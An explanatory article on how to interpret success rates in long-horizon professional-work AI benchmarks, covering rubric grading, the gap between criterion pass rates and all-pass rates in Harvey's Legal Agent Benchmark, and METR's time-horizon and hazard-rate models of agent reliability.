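# How to read success rates on long-horizon professional work benchmarks

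## What is a long-horizon work benchmark, and how does it turn work into a number?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI models. A long-horizon work benchmark uses tasks from professional life that would take a skilled person hours or days. Each task goes to an agent, which is an AI model that works by itself using tools such as files, code and a browser. The agent hands in finished work, such as a credit memo or an appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay. "Long-horizon" means that the task takes many dependent steps, so an early mistake can carry through to the end. Publishers usually sum up each model's results in one percentage.

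Older benchmarks resembled school exams. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) place MMLU and GPQA, two well-known sets of questions on academic subjects, in this group. Each question takes seconds or minutes, and a program checks the answer by exact match. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes short tests in law, in which a model read a contract and answered a question about it. A percentage from an exam is the share of questions the model got right. A deal memo, however, has no answer key. Two good memos can differ in order, length and emphasis, and both can leave out something a partner would want. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as success before a success rate can be calculated.

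The two families are less distinct than that suggests. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) contains 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 422 of them end in a message, not a file. One task is to give a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, which could pass for an exam question. But the agent works in a simulated office with 166 files on average, and it has to find the right valuation model and the right annual accounts before it can calculate the ratio.

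In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) put the average human time per task at 2 hours for APEX-Agents, 7 hours for GDPval, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, and 29 hours for the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects.

### From a request to a finished file

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes each step from task to score for 130 assignments in healthcare and finance. One finance task begins with a short instruction in which the sender says that a new client's first fund reports are due today and asks whether anything in the attached pack should stop them from going out. The pack's 13 files include price lists from several suppliers, two emails and the firm's policy on which price source takes precedence. Nothing in the instruction hints at the main problem, which is that somebody entered a share price as rand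 when the Bloomberg screen quotes it in South African cents. This overstates the fund's position by about $25.7 million.

Newer benchmarks typically combine short instructions with cluttered folders. In the Legal Agent Benchmark, which the legal AI company Harvey released in May 2026, instructions average fifty words and read like a partner's request to an associate. The files mix key documents with peripheral ones.

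The agent that takes on such a task has two parts, a model and a harness. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs its steps. In DAYJOB it supplies a terminal, a file editor and a task tracker, stops an attempt after 1,000 turns or six hours, and has the model condense its own history when that grows too long. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a point that leaderboards tend to hide: anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the model and the harness together. (The same guide uses "evaluation harness" for something else, the software that hands out tasks, records the runs and collects the grades.)

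The deliverable is what the agent hands in. In DAYJOB, this means the files the agent creates or changes, plus its final message when the task calls for a written answer. The agent's account of its work doesn't count as evidence. If the final message claims that a spreadsheet contains a reconciliation, the judge has to open the spreadsheet and check. Anthropic gives a similar example in which a booking agent says it has reserved a flight, and the check is whether the reservation exists in the database.

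### From the finished file to a score

Most benchmarks then grade the deliverable with a rubric, a list of requirements usually written by experts in the field. Each requirement is called a criterion and is normally marked as either met or not met. The rubric for the fund reports has 20 criteria. One requires the memo to put the overstatement between $25.5 million and $25.9 million. Another requires the memo to recommend holding the reports until somebody corrects the position. A third is not met if the memo wrongly flags the price of a different share.

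The judge is the person or AI model that decides whether each criterion is met. Finley and colleagues use a second AI agent, which opens the files, recomputes values and cites evidence for every verdict. The judge in APEX-Agents checks one criterion at a time and has access to the output and a log of what the agent changed, but not to the steps the agent took to get there.

A benchmark can also grade a deliverable by comparing it with another one instead of using a rubric. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has experts from the relevant occupation rank unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by people. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried detailed rubrics for the freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index*, but dropped them because a piece of design work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. Their evaluators compare the agent's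 files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

After the verdicts are in, someone has to choose how to combine the verdicts on each deliverable into a task score, and then how to average the task scores, because the work itself doesn't determine either method.

The same piece of work can score 95%, zero or full marks, depending on the grading rule. Suppose a bank asks an agent for a memo on a loan to a chain of bakeries, and the rubric has 20 criteria. The memo meets 19 of them but fails to mention that the landlord of the main bakery can end the lease before the loan falls due. It scores 95% if each criterion earns equal credit, but zero if all 20 must be met. Now suppose the memo is instead compared with one that an analyst at the bank wrote for the same loan. The analyst also missed the lease, and she left her recommendation until page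 six. A judge who doesn't know who wrote each memo prefers the agent's, so the task counts as a win and gets full marks.

Over a whole benchmark, these rules produce three different statistics:

- The criterion pass rate is the average share of criteria that the agent's deliverables meet. If *r* is the number of criteria met divided by the number in the rubric, this rate averages *r* over the tasks.
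- The all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which every criterion is met, that is, on which *r* = 1. Some leaderboards call it the task pass rate or full pass rate. In APEX-Agents it goes by Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a randomly chosen task meets every criterion.
- The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the agent's deliverable to another one, often a human's.

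Vidgen and colleagues use the all-pass rate as their main result because every criterion in their rubrics is essential to the task. They consider the average share of criteria met more informative for training a model, since it rewards partial progress.

Finley and colleagues also report results under intermediate rules, counting how many attempts meet at least 95% or 90% of the criteria and how many miss at most one. The bakery memo would pass under all of these. But their criteria are unweighted, so an attempt can pass under these rules whether the criterion it misses is decisive or trivial. In the fund task, a memo can identify the $25.7 million error, make the wrong recommendation on releasing the reports, and still pass at 95%. The usual scoring in Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues' benchmark, guards against this by giving a task zero if a basic condition fails, however good the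 rest is.

The criterion pass rate also depends on how results are averaged across tasks. Suppose an agent meets 22 of 44 criteria on one task and 81 of 90 on another. If the two tasks count equally, its criterion pass rate is the mean of 50% and 90%, which is 70%. If all the criteria are pooled, the rate is 103 out of 134, or 77%, because the task with the longer rubric counts for more. For the Legal Agent Benchmark, both Harvey and Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs benchmarks independently of the model developers, pool the criteria to compute this rate. Artificial Analysis counts tasks equally when it computes the all-pass rate.

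A win rate also depends on how ties are counted. An agent with five wins, two ties and three losses has a win rate of 50% if ties count as nothing, 60% if each counts as half a win, and 70% if each counts as a win.

Benchmarks also differ in how they score runs that don't finish properly. Vidgen and colleagues count a run of more than 250 steps as a failure. Finley and colleagues exclude attempts that end in an error, such as a time-out, from the average.

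The methodology page of Artificial Analysis is probably the best evidence that scoring rules are conventions, because one firm uses so many of them side by side. In its test on long PDF documents, an answer must meet every criterion to pass. For workflows in office software, it awards the percentage of objectives completed, but zero if the agent breaks any of the task's prohibitions. A data-analysis question counts only if the agent answers it correctly five times out of five. For GDPval, the firm reports an Elo rating, as used in chess, instead of a percentage, and calculates it from comparisons between pairs of models. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) combines rubric results with comparisons of analysis and presentation in a single rating.

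The scoring convention can also change while the benchmark keeps its name. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) gave the all-pass rate as the main number for the firm's run of the Legal Agent Benchmark. A later version also scores a task zero for a single material hallucination, such as a statement that contradicts the source documents. Vals AI's run of the same benchmark, *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), used to credit a criterion only if both of its AI judges passed it. It now averages the two judges' pass rates, which by itself raises the criterion pass rate.

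### The main benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) presents the Epoch Automation Reports, which consist of regular tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. HealthBench is included because it applies the same rubric method to medicine, although, unlike the other benchmarks, it grades replies in conversations rather than files from a long assignment. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

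| Benchmark | Kind of work | Who or what judges | Headline number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal documents for a client matter, in 24 practice areas | AI, criterion by criterion | All-pass rate |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer-based projects in 55 fields | Mostly scripts, with AI for a minority of tasks | Full pass rate |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | AI, criterion by criterion | All-pass rate on one attempt |
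| GDPval | Office work from 44 occupations | Human experts, comparing with a human's work | Win rate, often with ties included |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, many of them visual | Human evaluators, comparing with a freelancer's work | Automation rate: share of projects done at least as well as by the freelancer |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Regular tasks of a research organisation | Epoch AI, by the standards it sets for its staff | Criterion pass rate |
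| HealthBench | Replies to health conversations | AI, with physicians' rubrics | Rubric score, adjusted for length in the run by Artificial Analysis |

Sources can disagree about even a single entry in this table. Vals AI says Harvey grades each legal submission with two AI judges, while Artificial Analysis says it uses one. The two companies may be describing different versions of Harvey's method.

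### Three questions behind one percentage

People tend to read a headline number as the answer to their own question, which is often how much of the work they could use as it stands. Answering that question requires a standard for acceptable work and a count of the deliverables that meet it. The all-pass rate is such a count, with the rubric as the standard. So is the Remote Labor Index's automation rate, where the standard is whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The criterion pass rate counts criteria instead of deliverables. An agent that writes 20 memos and misses one criterion in 20 on each scores 95%, and so does an agent that writes 19 flawless memos and hands in one blank page, even though none of the first agent's memos meets every criterion and 19 of the second's do.

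Quality needs a separate measurement, because two memos can both pass while one is plainly better. Mazeika and colleagues measure it separately from their automation rate. For each project, evaluators also see deliverables from two agents and choose the one closer to successful completion or, if both succeed, the one of higher overall quality. The resulting Elo scale sets the human freelancers at 1,000, and agents can score higher. But a comparison alone doesn't show whether either deliverable is usable. A careful bank would have sent back both the bakery memo and the analyst's, even though the bakery memo won the comparison.

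The third question is how much work someone could hand over to agents, which depends on the size of the tasks as well as their number. The average project in the Remote Labor Index cost $633 and the median one $200, so a few expensive projects account for much of the value. An agent that completed only the cheaper half of the projects would have an automation rate of 50%, but those projects would make up far less than half of the total value. Mazeika and colleagues therefore report the dollar value of the completed projects separately. They also calculate how much the total cost of all the projects would fall if a buyer chose the cheapest successful option, human or AI, for each one.

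A criterion pass rate is an even poorer guide to this question. Hong and colleagues caution that the criteria an agent meets may be the easy ones, so the rate may not show how far automation has come in terms of time or difficulty. Brand and Burnham argue that the tasks in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean that AI could automate whole jobs. They expect people to delegate more of the execution and spend more of their own time planning and checking the results.

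## How can an agent meet 96% of the criteria and pass only 27% of the tasks?

On 19 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the Vals AI leaderboard for Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. It had met 96.3% of the criteria and passed 27.1% of the tasks. Both figures describe the same documents and come from the same judges. Much of the gap arises because a task has about 60 criteria and the agent must meet all of them to pass. An agent that misses one criterion in 27 will usually miss at least one in 60. But raising 0.963 to the 60th power predicts a pass rate of only about 10%, so this calculation must leave out something about how agents fail.

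### What a task asks for

The first public version, in May 2026, had 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 criteria, an average of about 60 per task. Grupen and colleagues broke real client matters into the pieces of work that a partner would hand to an associate, then used a pipeline that generates documents and scenarios to produce tasks in bulk. The public set has since grown. Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, a page by the company behind APEX-Agents, lists 1,749 tasks, including contract work for companies' in-house lawyers, and more than 100,000 criteria. The top score on Mercor's leaderboard is 27.4%.

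One task concerns the fictional purchase of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. Some of Crestview's contracts have change-of-control clauses, which alter the terms or give the other party new rights if the company gets a new owner. The agent receives a folder with eight important contracts and other possibly relevant material, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. It has to find the clauses, assess the risk to the deal and write a memo for the deal team and the board.

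The rubric for this memo has 57 criteria and covers nine legal issues planted in the files. Each issue accounts for four to nine criteria, on the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. An easy criterion requires the memo to say that a licence stops being exclusive once Crestview changes hands. Harder ones require the total financial exposure across all the contracts, or a reconciliation of contracts that define "change of control" differently. The memo passes only if it meets all 57. Harvey set this rule because it considers a report with eight of ten risks incomplete, since a missing risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes.

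For its leaderboard, Vals AI uses a separate set of 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each grade every deliverable, and the final score is the average of their all-pass rates. Argon's score corresponds to 65 passes out of 240 whole-task verdicts, two for each task.

Harvey's first results, from 26 May, were far lower. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7 first with 7.1%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 5.4% and GPT-5.5 with 2.1%. Models have improved since then, but the test has also changed. Harvey has removed 17 unsolvable criteria and replaced a mismatched document, and Vals AI runs the tasks in a modified harness, so the rise from 7.1% to 27.1% does not measure model improvement alone.

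Such low pass rates also leave few passes to compare. Grupen and colleagues sorted the practice areas into three groups, found a different leader in each, and concluded that no single model is enough for legal work. If their set also had 120 tasks and two judges, GPT-5.5's 2.1% pass rate would mean five passing verdicts out of 240, so its lead in one group would rest on at most those five.

### From one criterion to sixty

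Let *p* be the chance that an agent meets any one criterion, and *n* the number of criteria in the rubric. If success on one criterion has no bearing on success on another, the agent meets two given criteria with probability *p* × *p*, three with probability *p* × *p* × *p*, and all of them with probability

all-pass rate = *p*ⁿ

For *p* = 0.963 and *n* = 60, this comes to about 10%. An agent that misses 3.7% of 60 criteria misses 2.2 per task on average. If the misses are spread randomly across tasks, some tasks have four or five, and only about one task in ten has none.

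The table sets this estimate beside the results that Vals AI published.

| Model | Criterion pass rate | All-pass rate | *p*ⁿ for *n* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% | 10% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% | 7% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% | 6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.3% | 19.6% | 6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.8% | 17.5% | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% | 4% |

By the same formula, the criterion pass rate needed for a given all-pass rate is the *n*th root of that rate. With 60 criteria per task, an agent needs to meet about 98.9% of them to pass half of the tasks, and about 99.8% to pass nine in ten. An agent that meets 96.3% would have to eliminate more than two-thirds of its misses to reach 98.9%, and about 95% of them to reach 99.8%.

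### Why more tasks pass than the formula gives

Every model in the table passes more tasks than *p*ⁿ predicts, Argon by a factor of 2.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra by a factor of 4.5. The gap can be much larger for weaker agents. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* describes additional training for GLM-5.1, an open-weight model that initially met 85.3% of about 10,000 criteria across 180 test tasks. The formula predicts that it would pass one task in 7,000, but it passed 5.9%, or one in 17.

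The main flaw is the assumption that misses are independent. An agent that overlooks a contract fails every criterion that depends on it, which could be nine criteria in the Crestview task. An agent that produces no usable file fails every criterion in the rubric. GLM-5.1 did this often enough that, when it learned to always hand something in, it met 185 criteria it had previously failed, about as many as three tasks contain.

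Errors also spread within a document. In a finance task that Finley and colleagues describe, the agent had to compare the cost of processing cheques in-house with the cost of outsourcing. Qwen 3.8 Max counted electronic payments as printed cheques, so it based its comparison on 2,838 cheques for 2025 instead of 138. It then recommended outsourcing, which costs more at the true volume.

Clustered misses raise the all-pass rate, because further misses in a task that has already failed don't lower it. If the 60 criteria came in 30 pairs, and the agent always met or missed both criteria in a pair, the formula would give 0.963³⁰, or 32%. With 12 such groups of five, it would give 64%.

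Differences between tasks also raise the pass rate, even when misses within each task are independent. If half of a benchmark's rubrics have 20 criteria and the other half have 100, the average is still 60, but an agent that meets 96.3% of criteria would pass 47% of the tasks with short rubrics and 2% of those with long ones, or 25% overall. Real rubrics probably vary widely in length. Harvey reports that the training tasks for its Tenet model, which have the same structure as the benchmark tasks, average 50 criteria, with hundreds in the largest.

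Tasks can vary in difficulty as well as length. An agent that meets 99% of the criteria on half of the tasks and 93.6% on the rest averages 96.3%, and it would pass 28% of the tasks by the formula. Results by practice area suggest that the legal tasks differ a good deal in difficulty. Averaged across models, the all-pass rate on the Vals AI leaderboard is 30.5% in energy and natural resources, compared with roughly 12% for the whole benchmark.

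Any one of these explanations could alone bring the estimate close to 27%, and readers can't tell from the two headline rates which of them applies. They would need to know how many criteria each deliverable missed to narrow it down.

DAYJOB comes closer to providing that. Its top-scoring model, Claude Opus 5.5, meets every criterion in 24.7% of healthcare attempts. If misses were independent and the tasks alike, another 35% or so of attempts would miss exactly one criterion, so about 60% would miss at most one, but only 37.8% do. Only 62.4% of attempts meet at least 90% of the criteria, compared with about 99% if misses were independent. Opus 5.5 therefore has far more bad attempts, and far fewer that miss just one criterion, than independence would predict. Fixing every attempt that misses one criterion would raise its all-pass rate by only 13 percentage points, so to raise it much further,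 its developers would have to prevent the attempts that go badly wrong.

The targets of 98.9% and 99.8% are therefore too strict if failures keep clustering as they do now. Argon's 27.1% pass rate is what *p*ⁿ would give for about 35 independent criteria. With 35 criteria instead of 60, an agent would need to meet 98.0% of them to pass half of the tasks and 99.7% to pass nine in ten.

### Leaps, long rubrics and changed rankings

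When *p* is close to 100%, a small increase in it raises the all-pass rate considerably. With 60 independent criteria, an increase from 96% to 97% raises the all-pass rate from 9% to 16%, and an increase from 98% to 99% raises it from 30% to 55%. Much larger gains have little effect at lower values of *p*, where an agent that improves from 80% to 90% still passes fewer than two tasks in a thousand.

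Harvey's *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research* describes a harness in which the agent reads one document per turn and, every few documents, replaces its history with a memo of what it has learned. On 120 legal tasks, the harness raised the criterion pass rate by five to seven points, while the all-pass rate rose 2.6-fold for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.7-fold for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 result could accurately be described as a modest improvement in criteria met or as nearly four times as many tasks fully passed. Extra training for GLM-5.1 had a similar effect, lifting the criterion pass rate from 85.3% to 91.3% and the all-pass rate from 5.9% to 12.6%.

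Longer rubrics lower the all-pass rate. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents follow long company policies, also requires agents to meet every criterion, but its rubrics average 12.7 criteria. At that length, an agent with *p* = 0.963 would pass 62% of the tasks, compared with 10% if the rubrics had 60 criteria. Pass rates from the two benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly, even though both use the same pass rule.

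A longer rubric lowers the all-pass rate only if it adds requirements that a memo could fail to meet. Splitting a criterion that asks for both the size and the severity of a risk into two criteria doesn't change which memos pass. The formula would wrongly give a lower all-pass rate, because it holds *p* constant while *n* grows. Someone also has to decide which requirements belong in the rubric. Legal journalist Bob Ambrogi pointed out on LawNext in 2026 that Harvey sells legal AI, and that the tasks reflect its choices about what good legal work looks like.

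Under the all-pass rule, a single unsolvable criterion makes the whole task impossible to pass. Harvey removed 17 such criteria, about 0.2% of the held-out set's total. If each belonged to a different task, no agent could have passed 14% of the tasks while they were included. An agent also fails a task if the judge wrongly fails it on one criterion.

The two measures can also rank models differently. Alibaba's Qwen 4 Max met slightly more criteria than Meta's Muse Ember, 95.7% against 95.5%, but its all-pass rate was almost four points lower, at 21.3% against 25.0%. Qwen's missed criteria must have been spread over more tasks. Muse Ember did better for someone who can use only flawless memos, but the two are practically level for someone who repairs every draft anyway. The gap in all-pass rates is nine verdicts out of 240, or four and a half tasks, so it could easily be chance.

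Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the version that also fails a task for a material hallucination, shows a larger reversal. Muse Spark 1.3 meets 96.0% of the criteria and passes 8.9% of the tasks, while OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 meets 94.4% and passes 20.8%. The hallucination rule explains at least part of this, since Muse Spark averages 1.68 material hallucinations per task and Astra for Law averages 0.03.

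Ranking agents by pass rate and by average score usually gives fairly similar results. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, counts a run as a pass if its overall score reaches 85%. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.90 across its agents, but one agent ranks seventeenth by average score and eighth by pass rate.

### When the metric makes the jump

The same arithmetic came up a few years earlier in a debate about how language models improve as they grow. Several studies had reported "emergent abilities", which small models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric.

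A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose that the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with the size of the model, and that an answer is five tokens long. An exact-match metric multiplies the five chances together, just as all-pass grading multiplies the chances of meeting each criterion. As the chance per token rises from 50% to 90%, the share of exact answers rises from 3% to 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues also changed the metric on purpose to make apparently emergent abilities show up in vision models, where nobody had reported any.

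Later researchers accept that a metric can make gradual progress look sudden, but they dispute how much of the suddenness metrics explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two sets of multiple-choice questions to test models at successive stages of training. It scored them by accuracy and by two measures without a sharp cut-off, including the probability the model gave the correct answer. All three scores improved markedly only after the model's average error in predicting text had dropped below a certain level, so the tipping point appeared even on the measures without a sharp cut-off.

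*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models that differed only in their random starting point. Their results on an addition task fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any single token. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reprints plots from Schaeffer and colleagues and denies that the abilities in them "evaporate" when the metric changes.

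For the legal results, the earlier debate shows only that a doubled all-pass rate is not by itself evidence of a new ability, because the criterion pass rate may have risen by just a few points. The multiplication is not in dispute here, since it is explicit in Harvey's rule. But a smooth improvement in skill can still bring an abrupt change for the user. When the all-pass rate doubles, a law firm that can use only complete memos gets twice as many of them.

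### What the two rates leave out

The criterion pass rate counts a formatting slip and a missed liability equally. In the Crestview task, a memo that misses one of the nine planted issues entirely loses between four and nine criteria and scores between 84% and 93%. A memo that finds all nine but makes four small mistakes with dates and headings also scores 93%. An issue's weight depends on how many criteria the task's author wrote for it, so an issue with nine criteria counts more than twice as much as one with four, even if the second puts more money at risk.

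The gains from GLM-5.1's extra training show how different the errors behind a criterion pass rate can be. According to Harvey, the model became more exact, for instance by no longer rounding 1.9 to 2 mid-calculation, which fixed 243 criteria. It also invented fewer findings, which fixed 70. The first improvement therefore raised the criterion pass rate about three and a half times as much as the second, though many lawyers would presumably consider the second more important.

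The all-pass rate gives a draft with one slip the same zero as a worthless draft. On a briefing paper about a proposed acquisition, GLM-5.1 met 6% of the criteria before its extra training and 80% afterwards, but scored zero both times under all-pass grading. When Artificial Analysis first ran the legal benchmark in July 2026, 13 of its 28 models passed no tasks, so the all-pass rate couldn't separate them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, gives partial credit and notes that a pass/fail rule would have put four of its models between 1% and 4%.

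Other benchmarks also report intermediate pass rates, as DAYJOB does. Artificial Analysis shows how often an agent misses no criteria, at most one, and at most two. *HANDBOOK.md* adds a second pass rate that allows one miss, to separate near misses from wholesale failure. These rates depend heavily on the cut-off. In *EverydayBench*, 54% of runs pass at a cut-off of 75%, 32% at 85%, and 7% at 95%.

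Weighting the criteria accounts for their importance more directly. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, each criterion has a weight and, as in Agents' Last Exam, a solution can score zero if it doesn't meet a basic condition, such as passing the software's existing tests. Choosing weights is difficult, because somebody has to decide how many formatting errors are as bad as one missed liability.

Harvey's training reward for Tenet combines the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, and adds a bonus for perfect work. A partner reviewing the Crestview memo would probably ask about the legal issues first, but neither Vals AI nor Artificial Analysis reports the number solved on its leaderboard.

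## What do task length and repeated attempts do to a success rate?

The chances of getting each step of a task right multiply, just as the chances of meeting each item in a long rubric do. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the result, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 200 steps, the chance falls to 13%.

Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, because they can notice and repair mistakes. An agent that makes an error in a spreadsheet may see that the totals don't balance and correct it. If it repairs four out of five errors, the share of steps that do lasting damage falls from 1% to 0.2%, and its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. An unnoticed error can lower the chance of success by making later steps more likely to go wrong.

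The number of steps in a task isn't fixed in advance. Vidgen and colleagues compared successful and failed runs by the same agent on the same task in APEX-Agents, the benchmark of banking, consulting and law tasks. The successful runs took about six fewer steps on average, probably because an agent that gets stuck tends to repeat itself. A high step count can therefore result from failure as well as contribute to it. The time a person needs for the task is a steadier measure of its length because it doesn't depend on how the agent works.

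### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from the non-profit evaluator METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, at which an agent succeeds half of the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks the results.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), it usually collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR had no valid human timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it used until spring 2026, so it relied on an expert's estimate for those.

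Agents then attempt the same tasks, with six runs per task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half), and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

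An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one. If β is 1, halving a task's length doubles the odds, so the agent reaches four to one on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. If β is lower, the curve is flatter and the 80% horizon is an even smaller fraction of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a May 2026 METR report that put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. That eightfold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.67, but the 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 61 hours.

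The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take a person. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time. Someone who already knows the project would often be quicker, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can do any two hours of an employee's work.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had too few tasks that long. Its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models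 such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is presumably at the 50% success rate METR uses for its headline figures.

Faisal also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the length of tasks that the best models can complete. The 2025 paper put it at seven months, and METR (2026) at about 131 days for models released since 2023. But METR's newest tests include work that depends more on judgment, and models do worse on that work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

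The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with various assumptions about the human timings, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. But a systematic error in the timings as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it times a task, and counting them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

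Equal proportional increases in an agent's time horizon don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for an agent than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Ord's half-life

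Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for METR's data. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far into the task it is. This chance is called the hazard. If the hazard is constant, success falls off like the radioactivity of a decaying element, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life *T*:

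chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

An agent with a half-life of 8 hours completes 50% of 8-hour tasks, 25% of 16-hour tasks and 12.5% of 24-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The same agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 2.6 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 7 minutes.

The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by carrying on. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and a 50% chance of getting through Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

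Ord found that this curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. The ratio in METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which is within the margin of error. The curve also explains why both horizons had been doubling at nearly the same rate, every 212 and 213 days, because halving the hazard doubles the horizon at every success rate.

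Even then, people didn't fit the curve. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would therefore imply a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but theirs was more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

In February 2026, Ord gave up the hypothesis of a constant hazard for AI agents too, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which replaces *t*/*T* in the formula with (*t*/*T*)^*k*. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, at around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows the effect of *k* for a worker with a 50% horizon of 8 hours.

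| Human time for the task | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Typical AI agent (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 12.5% | 26% | 35% |
| 40 hours | 3% | 16% | 28% |
| **80% horizon** | 2.6 hours | 1.2 hours | 22 minutes |

The constant-hazard model thus underestimates success rates on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and overestimates them on shorter ones. The eightfold gap between the two horizons in METR's May 2026 report also suggests this, since a constant hazard would produce only about a threefold gap.

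A success curve that suggests agents become more reliable as a task goes on can also arise because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 2 hours on half of its tasks and 32 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard within each task. It completes 45% of 8-hour tasks and 30% of 24-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gives 45% at 8 hours would give only 9% at 24. The hazard seems to fall because nearly all the successes at 24 hours come from the easier half. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of the kind fitted to METR's data can't even rule out a hazard that rises during each task.

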